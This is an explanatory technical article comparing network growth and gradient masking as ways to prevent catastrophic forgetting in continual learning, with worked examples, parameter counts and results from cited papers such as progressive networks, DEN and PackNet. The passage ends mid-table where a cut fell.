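# Growing the network or masking its gradients: two ways to protect old knowledge in continual learning

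## What are the two strategies, and what problem do they solve?

Continual learning means training a model on tasks that arrive one after another, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. A neural network that has learned one task and then trains on another tends to lose the earlier skill, often quickly and almost completely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Two families of methods prevent a network from forgetting earlier tasks by preserving the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on which those tasks depend. Network growth freezes the old weights and adds new ones for each new task. Gradient masking keeps the network the same size and stops training from changing the weights that earlier tasks need. Either can bring forgetting to zero or close to it, but a growing network gets larger with every task, while a masked network gradually runs out of weights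 that training can still change.

### How learning one task damages another

Networks are usually trained by gradient descent. This method calculates the gradient, which is how much the error on the training examples (the loss) would change if each weight moved slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. During training on task B, the loss measures errors only on task B's examples, so it doesn't reflect damage to performance on task A.

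A model with two weights can show the effect. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at zero. In task A, the correct output for the input (1, 0) is 1. Training sets $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at 0, because $w_2$ is multiplied by zero. In task B, the correct output for the input (1, 1) is 3, but the model gives 1. The gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise by equal amounts until $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The model now gets task B right, but it outputs 2 instead of 1 on task A's input.

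The weights $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ would have solved both tasks, and training on the two examples in alternation would have found them. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) stresses that real networks that forget under sequential training can also learn both tasks when their data are interleaved, so a lack of capacity is not the cause. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) argues that a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well, so some good solution for task B probably lies close to the one already found for task A. Plain gradient descent on task B has no term that favors this nearby solution.

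In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that the many small updates made while learning a new task can erase an old one, rather than mostly canceling out as early researchers had hoped. They taught a small network the addition facts involving 1, then the facts involving 2. After a single round of practice on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones.

### Keeping old weights still, in two ways

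Both strategies repair the two-weight model. A gradient mask is a set of multipliers $m_i$ between 0 and 1, one per weight, applied to the gradients $g_i$ before each update, with $\eta$ as the step size:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i\, g_i$$

Gradient masking sets $m_1 = 0$ and $m_2 = 1$ while training on task B, so only $w_2$ changes. It settles at 2, and the model gets both tasks right. Growth instead freezes both weights and adds a third, $w_3$, which applies to the second input and is used only for task B. Training sets $w_3$ to 2.

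In both repairs, task B still uses $w_1$. Freezing a weight stops it from changing, but later tasks can still use it, which is how a new task can benefit from an old one. The example makes masking look easier than it usually is, because task A happened to leave $w_2$ unused. In an ordinary trained network, most weights contribute at least a little to the result, so a masking method has to confine each task to part of the network. Two well-known examples are PackNet, which prunes the network after each task, and hard attention to the task, which learns which parts to protect. The classic growth method, progressive networks, adds a new column of layers for each task.

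Both strategies are older than deep learning in its current form. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) cites a 2008 analysis by Fiona Richardson and Michael Thomas that listed new neural resources, non-overlapping representations in a fixed system, and the refreshing of old knowledge as ways to avoid forgetting. Growth corresponds to the new resources, and masking to the non-overlapping representations. The known weaknesses of these strategies have not changed much either. *SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) describes how methods that reserve weights for tasks eventually saturate a fixed network, and how growth avoids saturation but requires more computation.

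The idea of refreshing old knowledge survives in replay, probably the most widely used remedy for forgetting. Replay mixes old examples, either stored in a buffer or produced by a generative model, into the new task's training data, so the loss still includes errors on old tasks. It works well, but it needs extra training and a store of old data, which can be a privacy problem in fields such as health care. Gradient episodic memory, a closely related method from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), uses stored examples to check each update. If a step would raise the loss on those examples, the method replaces it with the nearest step that would not.

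The other standard alternative is a penalty on weight change. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, adds a term to the loss of task B:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after task A, $F_i$ is an estimate, derived from the Fisher information, of how much the weight matters to task A, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that equally stiff springs protected task A but left too little freedom to learn task B. A mask that fully blocks some updates and lets the rest through is the extreme case, with infinitely stiff springs on the blocked weights and none on the others.

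### Tasks, task labels and measures of transfer

A task, in this literature, is a body of training data with its own distribution and its own set of answers to learn. What happens at test time divides the field. In task-incremental learning the system receives each input together with a label that gives its task. In class-incremental learning it receives the input alone. van de Ven and colleagues illustrate the difference with musical instruments. Suppose that a network first learns to tell pianos from guitars, then saxophones from violins. In the task-incremental setting it only ever has to choose within one pair. In the class-incremental setting it must choose among all four instruments, although it never saw a piano and a violin in the same training phase. (In a third setting, domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same and only the kind of input changes.)

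Task-incremental systems usually have a separate output layer, or head, for each task, while class-incremental systems usually have one shared head that gains outputs as new classes are added. A method that uses different parts of a network for different tasks needs the task's identity to select the right parts, so on its own it solves only the task-incremental problem.

To measure results, researchers test the network on every task after each stage of training. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ once training on task $i$ has ended, with $T$ tasks in all. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined the two measures that most later work reports, average final accuracy and backward transfer:

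$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i} \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each old task, $R_{T,i}$, with the accuracy just after the network learned that task, $R_{i,i}$. Negative values mean forgetting. Average accuracy alone can't reveal forgetting, because a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one. If a method freezes everything an old task uses, later training can neither lower nor raise accuracy on that task, so $R_{T,i}$ equals $R_{i,i}$ and backward transfer is exactly zero.

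Forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on a new one, has two common definitions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took the accuracy on a task before any training on it and subtracted the accuracy of a randomly initialized network. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead took the accuracy just after training on the task and subtracted the accuracy of an independent network trained on that task alone. The second definition is more useful for judging growth and masking, because it is positive when frozen weights help a new task and can be negative when a fixed network has too few free weights left to learn the task properly.

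### How much do current models forget?

Large pretrained models still have this problem. In *LiT*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the nine-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-9B on eight tasks in turn, using a single low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. Backward transfer was −20.32 points on a 100-point scale. On one early task, classifying statements about US monetary policy, the final score was 0.81. An adapter trained on that task alone scored 69.76, though with a different learning rate.

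That task has only a few possible answers, so blind guessing would score far above 0.81. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost the knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, using transformers trained on invented biographies. When they continued training on new people only, recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without any of those facts reappearing, and then slowly declined. They traced the collapse to a shift of all the old internal representations in one common direction, which hid the facts without erasing them. The slow decline came from changes specific to individual facts, and only this loss lasted. Measuring accuracy only at the bottom of the collapse can therefore overstate how much knowledge needs protecting.

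Training settings also have a large effect on forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to select software tools. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. Some of the forgetting that growth and masking prevent may therefore be avoidable just by changing these settings. But the longest sequence in their main demonstration had two tasks, and small losses could still add up over twenty.

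The choice of tasks can also hide the problem. In *CL-VISTA*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that plain sequential training caused almost no forgetting when a pretrained video model learned question types split from a single dataset. The same training did cause forgetting on eight tasks that were more varied.

### Costs and reference points

Since freezing can settle the matter of forgetting, at least when task labels are available, the comparison between growth and masking is largely about what they cost. Five quantities matter:

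- stored bytes per task, including new weights, masks, and any old data or importance scores a method keeps
- training compute, the number of operations needed to learn a task
- training memory, which covers gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights
- inference cost, the time and memory needed to answer one input after training
- free capacity, the share of a fixed network's weights that new tasks may still change

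Papers often report only some of these. Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, proposed scores for model size, stored samples and computation, and Guo and colleagues measure training and inference separately. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, argue for giving all methods the same memory budget, because counting stored images but not stored features or extra weights makes some methods appear to use less memory than they do. Memory use can differ widely between methods. On a sequence of ten radar-signal tasks, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports 182.8 MB for gradient episodic memory and about 35 MB for replay.

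Two simple baselines help to place any result. One is joint training, in which a network learns from the data of all tasks together. The other is a separate network for each task. An early experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato includes both, on 20 tasks made from handwritten digits rotated by different angles, with five passes over each task's data:

| Method | Average final accuracy | Backward transfer |
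|---|---|---|
| Joint training on shuffled data | 0.89 | – |
| One network, tasks in sequence | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| One small network per task | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 0.89 | −0.02 |

Joint training usually serves as the practical upper limit on accuracy, though gradient episodic memory matched it here. If new tasks keep coming, joint training means retraining from scratch each time, so ten equal tasks take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of training instead of 10, and all the old data must stay in storage. Even so, *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?* (2023) found that several continual-learning methods used more compute for class-incremental learning on the ImageNet image collection than a network trained offline on everything.

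Using a separate network for each task is the opposite extreme. The networks cannot forget, but they share nothing, and storage grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The 0.67 in the table is lower than what they can achieve, because each small network had only a twentieth of the hidden units of the shared one. The equivalent for large language models is to train one adapter per task on a frozen model. This takes far less storage than a full copy per task, but requires a way to select or combine the adapters.

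For task-incremental learning, van de Ven and colleagues treat training a separate network for each task as the solution to beat on the trade-off between performance and resources. If a growing network adds as many weights per task as a separate network would need, it saves no storage and is worth using only if the frozen weights help with the new task.

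## How does a growing network protect old tasks, and how fast does it grow?

*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz et al., 2016) introduced the classic growth method, which adds a new column for each task and connects it to all the earlier ones. This design fully protects old tasks, but the added connections make the network's total size grow with the square of the number of tasks. Later methods add far less per task, but they usually have weaker transfer between tasks or allow some forgetting.

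### A new column for every task

A progressive network begins as a single column, an ordinary deep network that trains on task 1 until it stops improving. For task 2, the method freezes every weight in column 1 and adds column 2 with random starting weights. Each layer of column 2 above the first takes input from the previous layer of both columns. The links from column 1, called lateral connections, have their own trainable weights. Training on task 2 changes only column 2 and the lateral connections leading into it. Each later task gets a new column with lateral connections from all earlier ones.

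In symbols, layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(\sum_{j<k} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1} + W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the list of the layer's outputs, $W_{k,i}$ holds the column's own weights, $U_{k,j,i}$ holds the lateral weights from column $j$, and $f$ replaces negative values with zero.

Old outputs cannot change because of the condition $j<k$. For column 1 the sum is empty, so its outputs depend only on the input and its own frozen weights, and later tasks cannot change them. Column 2 depends only on the input, column 1 and weights that the method froze after task 2, so it is just as stable. The same reasoning applies to every later column, so backward transfer is exactly zero.

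Freezing column 1's weights would not protect its task if connections also ran from column 2 into column 1, because its units would receive new signals and their outputs would change. The design guarantees only that each frozen column's output stays the same, so the system still needs a task label to pick the right column.

If training drives all of a new column's lateral weights to zero, the column receives nothing from the old ones and works as a separate network for its task. In principle, then, lateral connections should never make a new task harder to learn, though in practice they sometimes do.

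*A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Control of Modular Soft Robots* (2026) still uses this design, with the same layer equation, and adds a sub-network for each new arrangement of a robot's modules.

### Counting the weights

Suppose that every layer has $n$ units. A layer's own weight matrix then has $n^2$ entries, and each lateral connection from an earlier column needs another $n^2$. Column $k$ has $k-1$ predecessors, so it needs $kn^2$ weights per layer. (The first layer is an exception, because every column receives the raw input directly.) For $K$ columns the total per layer is

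$$n^2(1 + 2 + \dots + K) = \frac{K(K+1)}{2}\,n^2$$

That makes 55 units of $n^2$ at 10 tasks and 5,050 at 100, while separate networks of the same width would need 10 and 100. At 100 tasks, 4,950 of the 5,050 units store lateral connections between columns.

In their experiments, Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral connections with adapters, small networks with one hidden layer. These predate the low-rank adapters now common in language models and differ from them. An adapter joins the outputs of all earlier columns at one level into one vector and rescales it. A matrix $V$ then reduces the vector to $n$ values, a nonlinearity is applied, and a matrix $U$ passes the result to the new column. Rusu and colleagues write that this keeps the number of lateral weights close to the size of the first column, however many columns there are.

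The dimensions they give for $V$ contradict that remark. The joined vector has $(k-1)n$ entries, so a matrix that reduces it to $n$ values has $(k-1)n^2$ weights, as many as the plain lateral connections it replaces. $U$ adds another $n^2$. Only $U$ has a fixed size, and the complete adapter is slightly larger than what it replaces:

| Tasks | Separate networks | Progressive, plain lateral connections | Progressive, adapters as specified |
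|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 64 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 5,149 |

*Weights per layer, in units of $n^2$.*

To keep the adapter at a constant size, its hidden layer would have to shrink to about $n/(k-1)$ values as columns are added. With 256 units per layer, the 101st column would then receive two or three numbers summarizing a hundred earlier columns. An appendix to the same paper describes the parameter growth as quadratic, which agrees with the count.

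### What the old columns contributed

Rusu and colleagues measured forward transfer in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a score. They used altered versions of the video game Pong, a set of Atari games, and 3D mazes called Labyrinth. For Atari, they trained the first columns on up to three source games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) and the last column on one of twelve other games.

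The transfer score measures the area under the learning curve, so both faster learning and a higher final level raise it. The score of a single column trained only on the target game is set to 100%. The table gives mean scores, with medians in brackets.

| Network | Pong variants | Atari | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained column, only the output layer retrained | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
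| Pretrained column, all weights retrained | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Progressive, two columns | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |
| Progressive, three columns | 222 (183) | 140 (111) | – |
| Progressive, four columns | – | 141 (116) | – |

On Atari, two progressive columns did no better than fine-tuning all weights, at 132% against 133%. Their advantage was that they preserved what had been learned on the source game, which fine-tuning overwrites. A frozen column of random weights scored only 96%, so the extra size alone does not explain the gain over a single column. Adding a fourth column raised the mean by one point. On Labyrinth, the mean was 491% but the median was 115%, so a few mazes account for most of the mean.

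These scores are also averages over the best three of 25 runs with different settings, so a typical run would have done worse. No network in these experiments had more than four columns, so the quadratic growth that dominates at 100 tasks had hardly begun. Each Atari column was also small, with three convolutional layers of 12 filters and one layer of 256 units.

Reusing old features on Atari gave positive transfer in eight of the twelve target games and negative transfer in two, while full fine-tuning gave positive transfer in five. In the worst cases, the new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual features and learned none of its own. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may lead training quickly to a poor solution, or to play that is good enough to discourage exploration. The best results came when a column combined old features with new ones.

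They also measured how much of the network the final column used by calculating how sensitive its choice of action was to each filter's output. As the number of columns rose from two to four, the network relied on a smaller proportion of the old filters, and the newest column's own filters mattered less. So the method adds weights at an increasing rate, while a shrinking share of the new capacity is useful. Rusu and colleagues suggested adding less capacity, pruning or compression as remedies, but left them to later work.

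### Adding units only when the loss stays high

A progressive network adds the same amount for an easy task as for a hard one. Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, made the amount depend on the task. Their method, usually abbreviated DEN, keeps one network and handles each new task in four steps:

1. It selects the old units that matter for the new task. To do this it trains a new output on the top hidden layer, with a penalty that sets most of the connections to zero, and then traces the surviving connections downward. It retrains only the weights in this part of the network.
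2. If the loss on the new task is still above a threshold $\tau$, it adds $k$ units to every layer and trains them. A penalty on each unit's whole group of incoming weights removes the units that contribute little.
3. It measures how far each old unit has drifted, as the distance between its incoming weights before and after training. If the drift exceeds a threshold $\sigma$, it splits the unit into two copies, so that the old and new tasks can each have a suitable version, and then trains again briefly.
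4. It stamps every added unit with the number of the current task. At test time, a task uses only units with its own number or a lower one, so units that arrive later cannot disturb it.

The first step depends on a sparse network, in which each unit connects to only a few units below it. Yoon and colleagues therefore train the network on the first task with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Without this penalty, tracing the connections downward would select almost the whole network.

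DEN matched the performance of separate networks with 18.0% of their weights on rotated, noisy digits, 60.3% on the CIFAR-100 collection of small photographs, and 11.9% on a sequence of 50 animal classes. On ten versions of a digit task, each with its pixels scrambled differently, the final network was 1.39 times the size of the base network, an average of roughly 4% of the base size for each task after the first. On the rotated digits, a version of DEN that chose how many units to add but did no splitting performed better than networks that always added 13 or 20 units per layer.

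DEN does not guarantee that learning a new task leaves old ones unaffected. A unit that drifts by less than $\sigma$ keeps its altered weights, and old tasks then use the altered version. This can help them, which a progressive network rules out, but it can also harm them. The check compares each unit only with its state before the current task, so small changes can add up. After nine later tasks, a unit could in principle have moved almost $9\sigma$ from where task 1 left it without triggering a split. On the rotated digits, Yoon and colleagues followed the first, fourth and seventh tasks to the end of training and saw no noticeable decline. That is reassuring for a sequence of ten tasks, but the design does not ensure it. A lower $\sigma$ would protect old tasks better but cause more splitting and faster growth.

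### Small transformations of frozen features

Another way to limit growth is to freeze one full network and train only a small correction to its features for each task. In *Efficient Feature Transformations for Discriminative and Generative Continual Learning*, Verma, Liang and colleagues (2021) did this for image networks by inserting a small trainable convolutional layer after each frozen one. The added layer adjusts the frozen layer's output for the current task without changing its shape, so the rest of the network needs no redesign and a pretrained network can serve as the base.

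The method saves weights by restricting which channels can mix. (A channel is the output of one filter.) An ordinary layer with $c$ filters of size 3×3 and $c$ input channels has $9c^2$ weights, because every filter receives every channel. Verma and colleagues split the channels into groups of $a$, and each new filter receives only its own group, which takes $9ac$ weights. A second set of filters, of size 1×1 and with groups of $b$ channels, adds $bc$ weights. For $c=256$, $a=8$ and $b=16$, the two sets have 22,528 weights in total, 3.8% of the ordinary layer's 589,824. In fully connected layers, the correction is one multiplier per output, so a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs needs $n$ new weights instead of $n^2$.

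In ResNet-18, a standard image network of about 11 million weights, growth ranged from 0.17% to 3.9% per task, depending on the group sizes. This rate does not depend on how many tasks came before, so the network grows linearly. At 3.9% per task, 100 tasks would make the network nearly five times its original size, compared with about 5,000 times for progressive columns with plain lateral connections.

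Such small additions can still raise accuracy substantially. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 image classes that Verma and colleagues divided into ten tasks, freezing the old network alone gave an average accuracy of 42.7%. Adding feature transformations that enlarged the network by 3.1% per task raised it to 66.8%. The gain was smaller in AlexNet, an older network with most of its weights in fully connected layers. On ten tasks from the larger ImageNet collection, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.4%, with 0.6% growth per task. Verma and colleagues note that single multipliers make it harder for this kind of network to adapt.

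They also compared final sizes after ten tasks from CIFAR-100, using a small convolutional network. Feature transformations brought it to 1.04 times its base size, and DEN to 1.81 times. They report 1.71 times for a progressive network, but ten full-size columns alone would come to ten times the base. The columns in that comparison must have been much narrower, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast the original design grows.

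The main drawback is reduced transfer between tasks. Task 7's corrections, for example, apply to the frozen base features and can't use anything learned on tasks 2 to 6. Verma and colleagues partly address this by starting each task's corrections from the previous task's values, which consistently improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, but training then overwrites those values. The method also relies on a good base, because a small correction can rearrange existing features more easily than it can create new ones. A good base is easier to get with a large pretrained model, where low-rank adapters use the same approach.

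Roy, Verma and Gupta (2023), in *Efficient Expansion and Gradient Based Task Inference for Replay Free Incremental Learning*, tried to restore the lost transfer. They add a few filters to every layer for each new task, which can also use the base and the frozen filters of all earlier tasks. To decide how many filters to add, they compare the new task's average gradient with the previous task's before training, calculating both on the previous task's model. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the new task gets fewer filters. The method stores only one compressed gradient, about 0.02% of the full gradient's size.

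On Tiny ImageNet, this gave 68.6% accuracy with a fixed growth of 3.7% per task and 68.5% with adaptive growth averaging 3.4%. Most of the gain over the 66.8% from feature transformations therefore came from reusing earlier filters. Adapting the growth to each task saved only a little storage.

The drawback is that growth becomes quadratic again, though much slower. If a layer starts with $c$ filters and gains $g$ per task, its width after $K$ tasks is $c+(K-1)g$, and its weight count rises with the square of that width. Roy and colleagues give growth as a percentage of the current network, so a constant percentage means larger additions each time. Over ten tasks, an 11.2-million-weight network grew to 16.3 million weights with a fixed growth of 3.9%, only slightly more than the 15.8 million for feature transformations at the same nominal rate.

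### Thinner connections between columns

Progressive columns have also made a comeback with cheaper connections. Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, keep a full frozen column for every robot skill but replace each lateral matrix with a low-rank one, in a method they call PNN-LoRA. In the notation used above,

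$$U_{k,j,i} = g_{k,j,i}\, B_{k,j,i}\, A_{k,j,i}$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the $d$ outputs of an old layer to $r$ values, and $B$ expands these back to $d$ values, so a connection needs $2rd$ weights instead of $d^2$. The gate $g$ is a single learned number between 0 and 1. Training can move it toward 0 to shut off an unhelpful column, or toward 1 to use a helpful one fully.

Column $k$ now adds $d^2 + 2rd(k-1)$ weights per layer, plus its gates, and $K$ columns need

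$$K d^2 + K(K-1)\,rd$$

The quadratic term is still there, because every new column connects to every old one, but it is much smaller. In the main experiment, each column has three hidden layers of 400 units, or about 340,000 weights. Twelve columns have about 4 million weights on their own, and the layer sizes imply about 25 million with dense lateral connections. With a rank of 8, for example, the lateral connections would add only about 1 million. At 100 columns, the same rank would give about 114 million weights, 80 million of them lateral, while dense connections would need 1.6 billion.

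Kushawaha and colleagues trained their network on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, one after another. Its average success rate was 97.8%, compared with 90.3% for separate networks, 77.4% for a progressive network with dense lateral connections, and 74.1% for DEN.

The dense progressive network's average is low only because it scored zero on two tasks, an assembly task and one with a shelf, where the separate networks scored 86.0% and 90.5%. On the other ten tasks it averaged 92.9%, slightly ahead of the separate networks' 90.7%. All of these columns preserved old skills, so the failure was in learning new ones. Kushawaha and colleagues attribute it to irrelevant signals from earlier columns, which dense connections always let through. Their own method changed both the rank and the gating, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

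The gates also let us estimate how much a new skill depends on old ones. When Kushawaha and colleagues trained a real robot arm to close a box, the lateral connections supplied 80% of the measured signal and the new column's own path supplied 20%. The system still stored a complete new column for that skill. Low-rank connections reduce the number of parameters needed for transfer, but they don't make the columns smaller. They also limit what a new column can receive from each old layer to $r$ combinations of that layer's features.

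CompoNet, another method for reinforcement learning, instead lets a new module combine the outputs of earlier frozen modules. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that the theoretical amount of computation needed for inference still grows with the square of the number of tasks, because each module depends on those before it.

### Growing only for novel tasks

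If a new task resembles an old one, the cheapest option would be to add nothing at all. Bakshi, Pattanaik and Srinivasan (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, built an explicit test of novelty into their Knowledge Fusion Network. For each task after the first, the method trains a separate small network, called a specialist, and then merges the outputs of all specialists through shared layers that feed a single classifier. Before merging, it calculates a score for each of a sample of training images:

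$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \lVert (I-P)\,\hat f(x) \rVert$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the new specialist's feature vector for image $x$, scaled to length 1, and $P$ projects it onto the space that the existing features span. A score of 0 means combinations of old features can reproduce the new ones, and a score of 1 means the new features lie entirely outside that space. The merged network gains a branch of 64 new channels if the average score is above 0.2, and none otherwise.

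The novelty test controls very little of the growth, however. Each task adds a specialist of about 2.8 million weights, whatever the task's score on the test, and the system keeps all of them. In a five-task experiment, the network had 14.15 million weights with the extra branches and 13.99 million without, so a perfect novelty test could have saved about 1%. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the network grows at least linearly with the number of tasks. After ten tasks from CIFAR-100, it had 28.1 million weights. Ten full-size copies of the 11.2-million-weight comparison network would have had 112 million, but that saving comes from the small size of the specialists, not from the novelty test.

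The test also never avoided adding a branch on real images, because all the incremental tasks in the image benchmarks scored between 0.57 and 0.73, far above the threshold. To check whether the test could distinguish old tasks from new ones, Bakshi and colleagues built an artificial sequence with known overlap between tasks. Tasks that fully repeated an earlier one scored around 0.1, a half-overlapping task around 0.7, and an unrelated task close to 1, so the score tracks novelty well. But a network that never added branches did at least as well on that sequence, with 98.3% average accuracy against 98.1% to 98.2% for the adaptive versions and 97.4% for one that always added them.

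The method also forgets, even though it never changes an old specialist once the next task begins, because the classifier and the shared layers that merge the specialists continue to train. In a single run on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 57.92 points from its peak, compared with 73.44 for a fixed-size network with replay. This was class-incremental learning, a much harder setting than the one in which progressive networks avoid forgetting. Still, the frozen parts achieved little alone in the five-task experiment. When Bakshi and colleagues removed the training terms that use stored old images to limit changes to the shared layers, forgetting rose from 37.55 to 81.60 points, and accuracy on the worst task fell to zero.

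Kushawaha and colleagues' robot system adds a column only if the stored skills it tries fail. A frozen language model compares an instruction with short descriptions of the stored skills and picks the most promising one for the robot to try. In one simulated run, the researchers withheld the drawer-opening skill. The language model first chose the columns for opening a door and for reaching. Both failed, so the system trained a drawer-opening column. Growth therefore depends on how many tasks the existing skills cannot handle. However, the system needs a reliable signal of success and time for failed attempts before learning starts.

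## How does gradient masking protect old tasks?

Before each update, a gradient mask multiplies every weight's gradient by a number between 0, which blocks the change, and 1, which allows it in full. This can preserve only the weights themselves, so preserving an old task's outputs usually also requires a forward mask, which records the weights or units that the task uses.

### Protecting weights is not the same as protecting outputs

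Masking the gradients of the weights an old task relies on doesn't always preserve its outputs, as the two-weight model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows. Suppose that in task A the correct output is always $x_1$, while $x_2$ varies but is irrelevant. Training sets $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, so the input (1, 0.5) correctly gives 1. In task B, the correct output for (1, 1) is 3. A gradient mask keeps $w_1$ at 1, so training raises $w_2$ to 2. The model now gets task B right, but task A's input (1, 0.5) gives $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. Task A's output changed even though $w_1$ didn't, because it also depended on $w_2$ staying at zero.

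Protecting $w_2$ too would preserve task A but leave no weights for task B to train. A forward mask avoids this by keeping $w_1$ and replacing $w_2$ with zero when the task label is A, so the output is 1 again. Task B still uses both weights.

Task A would have been safe without a forward mask if $x_2$ had been zero on all its inputs. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) proves a general version of this for layered networks. If a unit outputs zero on a given input, changing its outgoing weights by any amount doesn't affect the network's output on that input. Changing its incoming weights is riskier because it might make the unit active. Such changes are safe at any size only if the network forces the unit to stay off, as a forward mask on units does.

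### How protected weights can still move

Setting a gradient to zero does not always stop a weight from changing, because most optimizers use more than the current gradient. Momentum moves each weight by a decaying sum of past gradients, so the weight keeps moving if that sum still contains gradients from before the mask took effect. Commonly, 90% of the sum carries over at each step, and the leftover movement adds up to nine times the last step before masking. Resetting the sum before each task prevents this if the mask stays fixed throughout the task.

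Weight decay is a more persistent problem because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the gradient. In AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01 would shrink a protected weight by about 10% over 10,000 steps. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies its mask to AdamW's final update instead of the gradient, so neither momentum nor weight decay can change protected weights.

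Masking the finished update rather than the gradient also matters for soft masks. Adam and AdamW divide a running average of the gradient by a running average of its size. If a soft mask multiplies a weight's gradient by 0.1 at every step, both averages shrink tenfold, so the weight moves almost as far as it would have without a mask.

Zhang and colleagues also freeze the optimizer's running averages for protected weights. Unusually, their mask stops replayed old examples from disturbing the network's work on its current input, so the set of protected weights changes with every batch. Without the freeze, a weight's averages could still include gradients from its protected period after protection ends. In their tests on handwritten digits, however, letting Adam's averages include those gradients did not reduce accuracy (91.6%, against 91.5% with the freeze).

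Outdated averages did more damage in the networks studied in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023), where only a few units are active for each input. Most weights therefore have zero gradients at any moment. Adam and a similar optimizer, RMSProp, kept updating inactive units and made oversized updates when those units became active again. Many units stopped responding to any input, which made forgetting worse. Bricken and colleagues switched to gradient descent without momentum.

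Normalization can change an old task's outputs even if no weights change. Batch normalization rescales each channel by its mean and variance, and keeps running averages of both for use after training. Training updates these averages without gradients, so training on task B changes how the network rescales task A's images. A masking method has to freeze the averages or store a separate set for each task. Other kinds of normalization pool values across the units of a layer, so one newly trained unit can affect the rescaled outputs of all the others.

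### PackNet: prune, retrain, freeze

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, make room for new tasks by pruning. Once the network has learned a task, the method takes four steps:

1. In each layer, it sorts the current task's weights by absolute size and sets the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
2. It retrains the surviving weights on the same task, usually for half as many passes as the original training, to recover the accuracy that pruning cost.
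3. It freezes the survivors permanently.
4. It trains the pruned weights on the next task, starting from zero. The frozen weights still contribute to the output, so the new task can use what they compute.

The cycle then repeats, pruning only the newest task's weights. When the system returns to an old task, a forward mask sets all weights added after that task to zero, which restores the network trained on it. Mallya and Lazebnik also freeze the biases and all batch-normalization values after the first task. Learning separate biases for each task made no noticeable difference. Separate batch-normalization values improved accuracy, but the researchers decided against the extra storage.

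The main experiment used VGG-16, a large image network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About 134 million of its weights were available for sharing. Pruning half of them freed about 67 million for the second task. That task kept a quarter of those and released the rest, leaving about 50 million for the third. The third task kept about 13 million, leaving about 37 million for the fourth.

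Mallya and Lazebnik added three tasks in this way: recognizing bird species, car models and flowers. The table shows the percentage of images for which the network's first guess was wrong, averaged over all six orders of the new tasks. In the columns for PackNet, the first number is the share of weights pruned after ImageNet. After each later task, the method pruned 75% of that task's weights.

| Task | Separate networks | PackNet, 75% | PackNet, 50% | Learning without forgetting | New output layer only |
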